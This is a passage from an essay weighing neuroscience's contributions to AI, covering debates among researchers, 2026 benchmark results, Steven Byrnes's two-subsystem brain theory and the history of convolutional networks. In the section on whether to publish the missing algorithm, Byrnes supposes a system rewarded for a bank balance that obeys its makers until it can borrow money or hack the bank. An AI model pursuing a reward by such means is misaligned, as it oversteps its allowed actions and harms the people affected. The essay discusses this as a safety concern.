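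His opponent was Chris Summerfield of Oxford, who also worked at DeepMind and co-wrote the 2017 review with Hassabis and two others. Summerfield said he didn't disagree with the dilemma at all. He thought neuroscience had much to offer AI, but mainly tools and approaches, such as knowing how to frame a research question and design an environment to answer it, rather than theories of how the brain works. This is a large concession from a co-author of the review. A well-designed environment can improve a system's training experience, but knowing how to design one does not determine the system's architecture or learning rule.

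The two men also drew the boundary of neuroscience differently. Summerfield mentioned architectural constraints based on knowledge of memory, attention and task control, and said that these ideas span psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience. Gershman meant "actual biology" by the term. When the host reminded him that one of his own papers had recommended building an intuitive grasp of physics, other minds and cause and effect into machines, Gershman answered that this is psychology. Someone who shares his scepticism about neuroscience could therefore still expect a lot from experiments on children's reasoning. Gershman also didn't deny that neuroscience could contribute, and said only that its contribution had been "a little bit oversold".

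The dilemma also assumes that an engineer has either no theory or a finished one, when most have several partly developed ideas. Testing each one properly would take months and a great deal of computing power, so evidence that helped engineers choose among them would be useful even if it never suggested a new idea.

### Convergence as a weaker guide

Gershman recommends looking for convergence between engineering and neuroscience rather than taking inspiration from the brain. If neuroscientists find an engineer's algorithm in the brain, he considers this a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He says convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. It is most useful when the usual tests can't distinguish between candidate algorithms, because the brain then provides another benchmark. He warns against reducing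 the comparison with the brain to a single score, since engineers would soon start optimising for it.

Engineers should rely less on such a clue the more easily neuroscientists could have found it by chance. Suppose a laboratory has two methods, A and B, that score equally well, and thinks each is equally likely to be better for harder tasks. Neuroscientists then report signs of A in the cortex. If they would make such a report 60% of the time when A is the better method and 20% of the time when it isn't, the odds move to 3 to 1 in favour of A. If they would make it 50% of the time when A isn't better, the odds move only to 6 to 5, which gives the laboratory little reason to redirect a research team.

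Gershman's argument about observation gives some reason to fear that the second figure is high. If neuroscientists need an engineering theory to see anything in their data, they will tend to find the theories that engineers have already given them. His main example of convergence, the apparent randomness of neural activity at several levels, has this weakness. Researchers have proposed that the randomness helps the brain escape from poor solutions, sample from a range of possibilities, explore new actions or avoid overfitting. Engineers had a method for each of these purposes, so noise that seems to support all of the methods does little to help an engineer choose among them.

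Random spiking is a more useful example when the goal is to save energy. Engineers have built chips that use random spikes and need far less power than conventional ones, although it isn't yet clear which biological details matter for their performance. In a footnote, Gershman recalls telling the directors of Harvard's Kempner Institute, when the university created it, that if they really wanted to advance biologically inspired AI, they should limit the institute's computing budget to the wattage of a light bulb. They did not do so. Without such a limit, he writes, most AI engineers have non-biological options that are more convenient and more effective.

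Language research is a case where ideas clearly went from AI to neuroscience. Evelina Fedorenko, who studies the brain's language system at MIT, describes it in her statement for the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues. No other animal has human language, so neuroscientists had no model organism for studying its mechanisms until language models gave them a candidate. Her group compared the models' internal activity with brain recordings of people processing language and found that the two were similar. She now treats the models as laboratory organisms that researchers can damage and rebuild at will.

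By Gershman's rule, this similarity counts in favour of language models. But engineers had already built them and knew they worked, so the finding came too late to guide the original design.

### Will the two fields keep diverging?

In a January 2025 essay for The Transmitter, Dean Buonomano predicts that AI and neuroscience will go separate ways, as computer science and neuroscience did. When John von Neumann outlined the architecture of the modern digital computer in 1945, his 49-page report contained a single citation, to the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. He thought the workings of the nervous system were "prima facie digital", but the two fields soon separated.

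Buonomano sees the transformer, introduced in 2017, as the turning point. Until then, engineers working on speech and language had favoured recurrent networks, whose loops resemble the brain's. The transformer has no such loops, and he finds its difference from the brain as remarkable as its power.

Engineers are now reconsidering recurrent designs, partly because transformers use so much energy, but Buonomano doesn't expect this to bring them back to biology. Many recurrent networks depend on gates, operations that control what the network keeps and discards. Gates are easy to implement on a digital computer, but he thinks biological circuits have a much narrower range of operations available. As long as AI runs on digital hardware, its designers have little reason to accept the brain's restrictions.

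In the Brain Inspired debate, Summerfield had used the same gates to make nearly the opposite point, that gating in long short-term memory networks, a common recurrent design, closely resembles current theories of how the prefrontal cortex holds information. Both men may be right, because a gate and a rapidly changing synapse could do the same job by different means. Whether the network and the brain have converged therefore depends on which of Marr's levels one compares, and engineers will find it hard to use a claim of convergence that doesn't name the level.

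The comparison with computing has a weakness. Von Neumann wanted a machine that would carry out instructions quickly and exactly, which brains do badly. AGI researchers want machines that do what brains do well, so they have more reason to keep studying brains than designers of calculating machines had.

Buonomano also doubts the value of complete wiring diagrams. He points out that the engineers who build ChatGPT can inspect every connection in it, but this hasn't given them any immediate or deep understanding of how it works. This is less of a problem for the proposal to build a digital twin of a brain than for the hope of finding principles in a connectome, because a copy can work even if nobody understands it. But a copy of ChatGPT's weights works because engineers also know exactly what each unit does with its inputs, and a wiring diagram of a brain doesn't include that information.

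Twenty-seven researchers released the first version of the NeuroAI white paper in 2022. Cameron Berg, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued in an online forum that year that the paper should make readers take brain-based routes to AGI more seriously. A commenter whom another participant calls Paul, almost certainly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, disagreed. He wrote that scaling up simple systems was working much better than nearly all sceptics had expected, that the examples of what models couldn't do were becoming strained, and that existing insights from neuroscience mattered less and less relative to everything else in AI.

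Christiano's claim is a relative one, so it is consistent with AI having originally owed neuroscience a lot. Suppose an early AI system rests on four main ideas, two of them from the study of the brain, and a later one rests on twenty, including the same two. Neuroscience's share has fallen from a half to a tenth, but the later system may still need those two ideas to work.

Berg replied that the signatories included some of the best-known people in AI, several of them in senior positions at leading laboratories. Christiano answered that a view can lose popularity even while 27 people hold it. He said that neuroscience had once been prominent in DeepMind's public messaging but had since receded, he thought because it hadn't played a part in the company's major results. He also cited a survey in which about 17% of language processing researchers thought that scaling would solve practically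 any problem, and guessed that the share would have been below 5% before 2018. Because the earlier figure is a guess, the comparison is weak evidence of a trend. In the same survey, 60% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire at least one of the top five results in 2030.

Another participant objected that the trend in past insights is a poor guide, because better brain measurements could arrive within a decade and change the situation abruptly. Christiano accepted that more detailed measurements might produce a different and more useful kind of insight, though he doubted that it would come from brain scanners. He still thought the current trend had some predictive value. That seems right for the next few years, although the trend can't rule out an unprecedented discovery.

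### What recent systems add

Anyone making Christiano's argument at the end of 2026 has much more evidence to use. One relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions of ARC-AGI measured passive reasoning, while the third measures whether an AI agent can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored so low on the ARC-AGI-3 games that the company was puzzled. No frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of Sol's low score to the way the test was set up. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in running costs, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

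That figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. Astra reached 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies.

Among newer systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability, with a score of 65 in mid-November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but thought it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", which a single score can miss.

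OpenAI and Anthropic don't present these systems as models of the brain. The systems' progress somewhat weakens the argument from missing abilities, which depends on more data and computing power not closing the gaps. One of the 2023 white paper's examples of what made AI fail was a change to a video game's rules, yet Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games well enough to score 62.7%.

The effect of the harness bears on continual learning too. Zador and colleagues dismissed stores of notes and longer inputs as workarounds for a system that doesn't really learn. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on two settings of roughly this kind. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other compressed old material to make room for new. With both on, the model solved all six levels of the game in which no leaderboard model had got past the first. This shows that such workarounds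 can supply some of the adaptation that supporters of NeuroAI said was missing, though a puzzle game is too short to show that notes can replace years of learning on the job.

Robots have also made some progress on physical skill. PYMNTS reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But a production line is far more predictable than a stranger's kitchen, where one failure in every 25 attempts would be a high rate for handling fragile items such as eggs.

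This evidence against neuroscience is weaker than it may appear, because the leading laboratories don't publish the full designs of their models. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a finding about the brain influenced some component. They can say confidently only that the models aren't presented as models of the brain.

It is also unclear whether any of these systems is AGI. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work but published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work. In his statement for Fellous and colleagues, Christopher Kanan says he doesn't expect language models to lead to a human-like mind because they make things up, don't learn from experience and think only when prompted. He predicts that the first genuinely human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be language models.

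The success of transformers also does not show that an approach based on neuroscience would have failed. Transformers have received nearly all the money, so their results show that they can do a great deal when well funded. Those results would be stronger evidence against the alternative if it had received comparable funding and fallen behind.

### Replies from NeuroAI researchers

Blake Richards, of McGill University and Google, answers the critics by changing what neuroscience is supposed to contribute. In his statement for the workshop report, he argues that any intelligent system, whether a brain or a language model, must follow certain general principles. Just as birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with lift and friction, brains and machines both have to deal with credit assignment, control and representation (how a system encodes what it knows). Researchers in each field should therefore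 want to know what the other has found.

This is plausible, but a shared problem can have different solutions. A bird gets lift and thrust by flapping its wings, while an aeroplane has fixed wings and a separate engine. Artificial networks solve credit assignment with backpropagation, and neuroscientists still don't know how the brain solves it. If the principles are general, engineers could also discover them without studying a brain. Gershman would accept most of Richards's view, since he thinks the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the structure of the problem it has to solve. They seem to disagree mainly about whether studying biology is an efficient way to find the answers.

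Richards has a better point about history. Early AI researchers split into two camps. One used logic and hand-written symbolic rules and expected little from neuroscience. The other took its ideas directly from the brain and emphasised parallel processing, control and learning from experience. The symbolic camp led at first, but the other camp's methods now dominate AI. On this account, every large language model is a success for the camp that looked to the brain, however little the model's designers think about neurons. Buonomano accepts part of this, since he credits neuroscience with the practice of storing information in connection strengths.

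AI did take ideas from neuroscience, but it took them long ago and they are very general. The idea that a machine should learn by adjusting connections doesn't specify how many connections it needs or how to adjust them. Christiano could accept all of Richards's history and still maintain that little of comparable importance has come from studying the brain since.

Cornelia Fermüller, a computer vision researcher at the University of Maryland, gives a more specific example in the same report. Many engineers have a robot build a three-dimensional model of its surroundings before it moves, whereas animals often act directly on simpler cues, such as the time left before they reach an object. An object of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *θ* = *w*/*d* in the visual field. If the animal approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its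 rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, the time to contact, so the animal can estimate this time without knowing its own speed or the object's size or distance. For example, if an object spans 2 degrees and that angle is growing by half a degree per second, the animal will reach the object in about four seconds at its present speed.

Fermüller and her colleagues have shown that cues like this can be enough for a machine to pass through openings or jump. This partly answers Gershman's challenge to say which details to copy, because an engineer could program the calculation directly. But the calculation covers only a small part of what a general system has to do. Fermüller herself describes a wide gap between mainstream AI, which succeeds at language, vision and audio but is biologically implausible, and brain-inspired hardware, which engineers have so far applied mostly to low-level tasks.

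Other researchers point to failures that scale hasn't fixed. One article in The Transmitter discusses adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that an AI system misreads them. In one case, a little added noise made a system classify a dog as a microwave. The article reports that the problem affects language models as well as vision systems, and that larger data sets and more computing power have not solved it. People are much harder to fool this way, so the brain may well contain a solution that engineers could use. Neuroscientists would first have to work out what makes the brain so resilient.

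## The case that a few findings about the brain would be enough

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, roughly agrees with the critics that nearly all neuroscience is irrelevant to AGI, but he thinks a small part of it could be decisive. He argues that a designer needs to know how the brain learns and what motivates it, and can ignore almost everything else. If he is right, neuroscience's poor record so far doesn't reliably predict what it will contribute, because one or two missing findings could change that record quickly.

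### A rhythm in one line of code

Byrnes makes the argument in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an essay online by September 2020. He begins by pointing out that even a tiny circuit can be hard to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson described a circuit of 37 logic gates that he had produced by simulated evolution. It did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts, apparently by exploiting electrical side effects that a human designer would have avoided. Neurons have many side effects too. The stomatogastric ganglion of lobsters has only a few dozen neurons, and researchers know how they connect, but decades of work haven't fully explained how they produce their output. Byrnes takes this example from a history of neuroscience and says he hasn't checked its references.

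The ganglion's output is a simple rhythm. An engineer who needs a rhythm can write *y* = sin(2π*ft*), where *f* is the number of cycles per second and *t* is the time, without studying lobsters. Byrnes generalises from this example. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a circuit does something useful, people should be able to work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. On this view, a designer needs the brain's high-level data structures and learning algorithms, but not the spikes and chemistry that implement them.

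He is most confident about the neocortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which control instincts. If an instinct helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, there would be no simple account of what it is for. He therefore concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons, because any detail of the worm could be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

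The rhythm is a very favourable example, though, because once you can describe it, you can produce it. Many tasks aren't like that. Anyone can explain what it means to find the prime factors of a large number, but nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. "Build a good predictive model and act on it" similarly describes what AGI researchers want but not how to get it, and Byrnes concedes that the neocortex uses some techniques that nobody yet understands. In Marr's terms, he gives good reasons to skip the implementation level, but the designer still has to find the algorithm.

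In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post last revised in January 2026, Byrnes gives a better reason to expect that algorithm to be manageable. A learning algorithm is usually far simpler than what it learns. The digit-reading network described earlier has about 1.3 million connections, and a rule a few lines long set their strengths. If most of the complexity in an adult brain arose the same way, a designer needs only the rule. Byrnes adds that people invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors had to deal with. He can see how a method based on very general regularities might eventually manage that, but not how a collection of special-purpose tricks could.

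### The learner and the teacher

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part *learns from scratch*, meaning that its output is no more useful than chance until it has learned something. Its learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns can still be innate. He estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This *Learning Subsystem* consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*, which contains the instincts and sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

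His next post, *Two subsystems*, uses a mouse to explain why an animal needs both. An expanding dark shape in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a bird is diving at the mouse. Evolution can't just connect the visual cortex to the escape response, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genes don't determine which of its neurons will come to represent birds. So the mouse has a second visual system in its brainstem, with an innate detector for expanding dark shapes. Rewards account for much of the difference between species. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social status, so similar learning machinery acquires very different skills.

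It is harder to explain how an innate system could respond to things it has no concept of. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience and AI researcher, discusses this in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but his brainstem has no idea what a scientist is. Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each of which learns to predict one innate response from activity in the learner. A simple way to write this is

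*p* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is the activity of one neuron in the learner, each *w* is the strength of that neuron's connection to the assessor, and *p* is the predicted response. If the actual response is *r*, each *w* then changes in proportion to (*r* − *p*) × *x*. Neurons whose activity helps to predict the response gain influence, and the others lose it. A baby laughs when it is tickled, because it detects a little danger while being basically safe. The assessor for laughter learns what the cortex was representing at such moments, and years later it can respond to a joke.

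This theory at least has a place for all five items in the design specification. The learner would supply the learning rule and most of the architecture. The steering part would supply the objective and influence the training experience, and the two parts together would select actions. But the theory still leaves most of these items unspecified. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes writes that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations offered in support of some of them have no practical use.

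He also admits he doesn't really know which parts of the steering system an AGI would need. He suggests a drive for curiosity, a drive to pay attention to people and their language, and some signals that help set up the learner. Curiosity alone might not be enough, because a system with no other drive could spend forever finding patterns in clouds. The human steering system also includes the social instincts, and nobody knows how the brain implements those. Marblestone, who finds the theory promising, says its details are far from validated and that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

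### Which findings would be decisive?

Byrnes's predecessors had similar ideas with different emphases. Of their work, Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) attributes the least to innate structure. Cannell proposed that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. He was arguing against *evolved modularity*, the view in evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. He estimated that 99.999% of the adult mind comes from culture, but didn't show how he calculated this.

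A general learner of this kind needs something to decide which parts of the cortex should work together. Cannell gave this job to the basal ganglia. If the cortex has *N* modules, there are *N*² possible routes from one module to another, and each route has a gate that multiplies the signal by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). With 100 modules there are 10,000 gates, and a controller in which every gate could influence every other would need 10,000², or 100 million, connections. Cannell thought that a larger *N* would be feasible only if most of these connections were missing. An engineer could start building from this description, but Cannell called it extremely oversimplified and wasn't sure whether the brain routes signals this freely.

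Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, kept more innate structure. They proposed three hypotheses:

- **The brain optimises cost functions.** A cost function measures how badly a system is doing some job, and learning reduces it. The simplest way to do this is to change one connection slightly and see whether the cost falls. A brain with 100 trillion connections that tested one per second would need about three million years to try each of them once. The brain must therefore have a much more efficient method of credit assignment, although theories differ on what it is.
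- **Cost functions differ between areas and change during development.** The digit network has a single cost for all its layers, whereas each brain area might have its own. An area could first learn to find faces with a crude innate cue, such as two dots above a line, and later use the faces it has found to learn about expressions.
- **Specialised structures make the optimisation efficient.** For example, areas whose neurons form many loops may suit short-term memory, and the thalamus may direct information between areas.

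The second hypothesis conflicts with Cannell's view that data is "all that matters". Marblestone and colleagues saw no reason to think that a generic learner would pick up what people need to know in the order they need to know it. They proposed that evolution provides a sequence of cost functions, each preparing the learner for the next. Marblestone's later essay describes a 2012 model that works this way. The model starts with an innate detector for things that make other things move, which it uses to learn what hands look like. It then learns where people are looking, using the assumption that people tend to look towards hands.

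Marblestone and Byrnes also disagree about what AI is missing. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone writes that modern AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, and that neuroscience can help most with training signals. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a far better learning algorithm that researchers have yet to discover. An engineer who could fund only one research programme would get different advice from each of them. If general intelligence depends on a long series of evolved training signals, a few findings may not be enough. Byrnes can still argue that a few would be enough only if most of these signals produce specifically human motives and a capable machine could do without them.

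Byrnes decides what a machine could do without by looking at people who lack certain instincts or parts of the brain. High-functioning sociopaths don't have the usual social instincts, but they can master science and carry out elaborate plans, so he concludes that those instincts aren't necessary for general intelligence. He makes the same argument about the cerebellum, since people without one can live independently and hold down a job. This is a reasonable way to rule things out, but other parts of the brain may have made up for the loss, and Byrnes accepts that sociopaths probably keep some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys.

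Ruling things out also can't show which of the remaining findings matter. The best evidence would be an ablation, in which researchers remove the borrowed component from a working system and measure how much worse it gets. Nobody can yet do this for the cortical algorithm, because nobody has built a system that uses it. Until then, anyone who calls a finding decisive is making a prediction. Byrnes is confident in his theory mainly because he has spent years using it to explain facts about the brain and behaviour without reaching a dead end. That is some evidence, but he is judging his own explanations.

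### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

The middle view would be much stronger if the whole cortex used a single learning method, since researchers would then have one algorithm to find instead of dozens. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed how similar the cortex looks from one area to the next. However, some older parts of the human cortex have three layers instead of the usual six, and Byrnes cites a map that distinguishes 180 areas. He regards these differences as variations in the settings of one algorithm, because the three-layer cortex changes gradually into the six-layer kind. By contrast, a programmer couldn't turn a sorting program into a completely different type of program in small steps while keeping it useful at every stage.

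Rewiring experiments are more direct evidence. Cannell's essay describes a 2000 study in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Blind people have learned a crude form of vision from a device that stimulates the tongue. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of blind people who navigate by the echoes of their own clicks, and found that they processed the echoes largely in "visual" cortex.

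A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed to evidence against its thesis. The same tasks occupy much the same places in nearly everyone's cortex. Damage to one place can cause a specific and lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Many mammals can do complicated things soon after birth. The commenter suggested that general learning may be an inefficient fallback for when specialised modules fail. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys any software stored on it, so the disabilities fit both theories. The consistent locations also fit both, because if the nerves from the eyes always lead to the same area, that area will always learn to process vision.

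The ferret result makes it hard to believe that each sensory area can do only one job. But the rewired cortex saw less well than normal visual cortex. Cannell blames crude surgery, though auditory cortex may also have some innate structure that suits sound. The experiments are weaker evidence about areas that handle planning or language than about sensory areas.

Byrnes also argues from the cerebellum, whose roughly 50 billion granule cells seem to combine nearby inputs at random. Later stages can't use a random mixture until they have learned which combinations are informative. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or about 8 billion bits. Choosing one of 16 neighbouring inputs for each granule cell takes 4 bits, or 200 billion bits for all of them, which is 25 times more than the genome contains. So the genes can't list the connections one by one. They could still generate orderly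 wiring from a short rule, so the arithmetic alone doesn't prove that the wiring is random. Byrnes also relies on a report that genetically identical fruit flies differ in their wiring at a similar stage.

If the cortex starts out useless, newborn babies must depend on the brainstem. Some researchers think they do, but this is difficult to test. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. Older babies are easier to study, but that doesn't help much, because by three months they have had about four million waking seconds to learn.

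On balance, the evidence makes it plausible that most of the cortex learns in a similar way, but it doesn't show what that way is or that it is simple. Cannell adds that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the visual cortex when trained on suitable data. He takes this as support for a single cortical algorithm, but it also means that an engineer can't tell from the features which algorithm the brain uses.

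The simpler the missing algorithm is, the more likely engineers are to find it without looking at a brain. Byrnes counts an AGI as brain-inspired if its designers copied *or reinvented* the brain's algorithms, which is sensible for predicting how it will behave. But designers who reinvented those algorithms would have converged on them without guidance from neuroscience.

### Whether to publish the missing piece

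Byrnes hopes nobody finds the algorithm soon. He wishes everyone would stop trying to work out the details of how the brain learns until research on AI safety has made much more progress, because he thinks those details do a lot to make AI powerful and very little to make it safe. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a brain-like AGI could learn everything from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. If so, publishing the algorithm would put AGI within reach of a huge number of people, with little warning. In January 2026 he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he allowed that it could come earlier or later than that.

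For this reason Byrnes concentrates on the steering part. Developers can reward a learner for anything, including increasing a bank balance. He expects a system rewarded that way to do what its makers want until it is clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank. Since a machine doesn't need social instincts to be capable, developers in a hurry will probably leave them out. He wants to learn how the brain makes people care about one another before anyone builds the learner, so that developers have something better to build into it.

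People with similar views of the brain disagree about how dangerous AGI would be. Cannell expected AGI to have a fairly human mind by default, because it would learn from human data. He proposed training early systems in simulated worlds that they didn't know were simulated. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscience author whose work influenced Byrnes, argues that a cortex poses no threat because it has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex.

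Studying the steering part first may be less safe than it sounds, because if Marblestone is right that training signals are what AI lacks, findings about them could also bring AGI closer. Research on songbirds shows how hard it is to separate findings that help with safety from those that help with capability. According to the Asterisk essay, a young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it learned from its tutor, and the error signals stop when it sings to a mate. This tells researchers what motivates the bird, but it also shows them an efficient way to learn a skill. Byrnes could reply that he mainly wants to understand kindness and guilt, which a developer interested only in capability has less reason to copy. That focus reduces the risk as long as researchers can tell in advance what a circuit is for.

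Another objection is that language models may reach AGI first. Marblestone accepts that if large enough models can manage without continual learning or a built-in model of the world, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. In that case, withholding it would protect nobody. Byrnes discussed the progress of these models in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026 with a podcast host named Liron. He no longer said that language models would plateau, and he supposed that he would have underestimated them if forced to guess in advance. But he still thought they would never match people in some respects, especially on tasks far from anything in their training data. He thought they get their power mostly from imitating human text, whereas the brain relies on reinforcement learning and planning.

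GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games, later that year, count somewhat against this prediction. But they don't settle it, because Byrnes has much longer projects in mind, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Language models might also fall short of AGI but become good enough researchers to find the brain's algorithm. Byrnes doubts this, but if it happened, keeping human neuroscientists from publishing might not delay AGI by much.

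## What AI took from neuroscience in four well-known cases

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a network of such units that learns to classify patterns by adjusting its connection strengths when it makes a mistake.

People on both sides of the argument cite convolutional networks, learning from reward, experience replay and attention, which are much more specific than these early ideas.

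### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network searches every part of an image for the same small features. Its history goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. Each cell responds only to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. A *simple cell* fires most for a light or dark bar at one angle and position. Its receptive field has separate regions that respond to light and to darkness, and researchers can predict the cell's response to a new image by adding up the regions' contributions, as *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains.

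A *complex cell* also prefers one angle, but it responds just as strongly when the bar moves a little to one side. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020), Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably takes its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different places.

Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a working program. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. Fukushima (1980) solved this problem in *Neocognitron* by alternating layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. Each S-cell detects a feature in a small area. Each C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in a group of neighbours does, so a small shift in the pattern makes little difference. The next pair of layers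 repeats the process on the previous pair's output, detecting more complicated features over a wider area. By the final layer, each pattern activated just one C-cell, wherever the pattern appeared.

Fukushima knew where he was departing from biology. He wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive signals that haven't passed through simple cells, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of information. He also arranged his S-cells in planes, in which all the cells have identical input connections, shifted to different positions. When one cell responds most strongly and strengthens its inputs, the program makes the same change to every other cell in the plane.

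He admitted that nobody knew whether or how real synapses keep in step like this. As evidence, he cited the finding that after researchers remove half of the region that receives signals from a fish's eye, nerves from the whole retina grow back into the remaining half in an orderly, compressed map. That suggests brains can wire themselves neatly, but not that distant cells all learn the same thing.

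Nine years later, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined a similar architecture with backpropagation. They trained the network on handwritten zip code digits from real US mail (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*). With 9% of the handwritten test digits left unclassified, its error rate was 1%. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters to learn, because many connections shared a weight.

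An example shows where such savings come from. It uses an image of 32×32 pixels (1,024 in total) and a single *feature map*, a grid of 28×28 units (784 in total) that all detect the same feature in different places.

- If every unit connects to every pixel, the map needs 784 × 1,024 = 802,816 weights.
- If each unit connects only to a patch of 5×5 pixels, the map needs 784 × 25 = 19,600.
- If all the units also share one set of weights, the map needs 25.

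Connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image cuts the number of weights about 41-fold. This follows the biology, since cells in the visual cortex have small receptive fields. Sharing the weights among units cuts the number another 784-fold, but departs from the biology.

Gershman argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contradicted weight sharing. If units share their weights, their receptive fields must be shifted copies of one another. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper described simple cells with differently shaped fields, some narrow with broad flanks and others wide with thin flanks. The fields ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. In 1974 they reported that receptive fields get larger with distance from the centre of gaze, which is also inconsistent with weight sharing.

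Variety among cells is compatible with weight sharing, because a network has several feature maps and each can detect a different feature. The 1989 network had four in its first layer. The 1974 result is harder to reconcile with shared weights. A bar detector near the edge of the visual field would have a larger receptive field than a similar detector at the centre, whereas shared weights make the two the same size. Gershman mentions that some recent computer vision systems vary their processing in this way, so engineers may yet find a use for the detail that Fukushima left out.

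Le Cun and colleagues' account suggests that the design could have come from engineering alone. They justify small patches by the "well-known advantages" of detecting local features, and shared weights by the argument that a detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful elsewhere. They note that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had already described weight sharing in 1986, and they present the architecture as a way to build geometric knowledge into the network. They call their layers "reminiscent" of the neocognitron but don't cite Hubel and Wiesel. Engineers had also used local connections in the perceptron in the early 1960s, at about the time of Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries.

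However, Fukushima had published the whole arrangement by 1980, guided by Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, and LeCun's group knew his work. Engineers would most likely have found convolutional networks without neuroscience, but later.

The neocognitron lacked a good way to learn. Even with backpropagation, convolutional networks didn't take off until 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far exceeded the previous best results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. Lindsay takes this as proof that the features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, and "simply needed appropriate learning algorithms and data". That is a fair reading, but most of the work went into the data and the learning algorithm, and neither came from research on the visual cortex. She adds that when computer vision researchers have varied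 the design since then, "correspondence with biology is not a driving factor".

Convolutional networks do better on the four questions than dropout did. Their alternation of feature detectors and pooling units came from neuroscience, and it determined how the connections were laid out. AI researchers probably arrived at this design sooner as a result. The design falls short on generality, because it covers only part of the architecture for one sense, vision. Even in vision it no longer looks essential. Since 2020, vision transformers, which have far less of this structure built in, have matched or beaten convolutional networks when they have enough training data.

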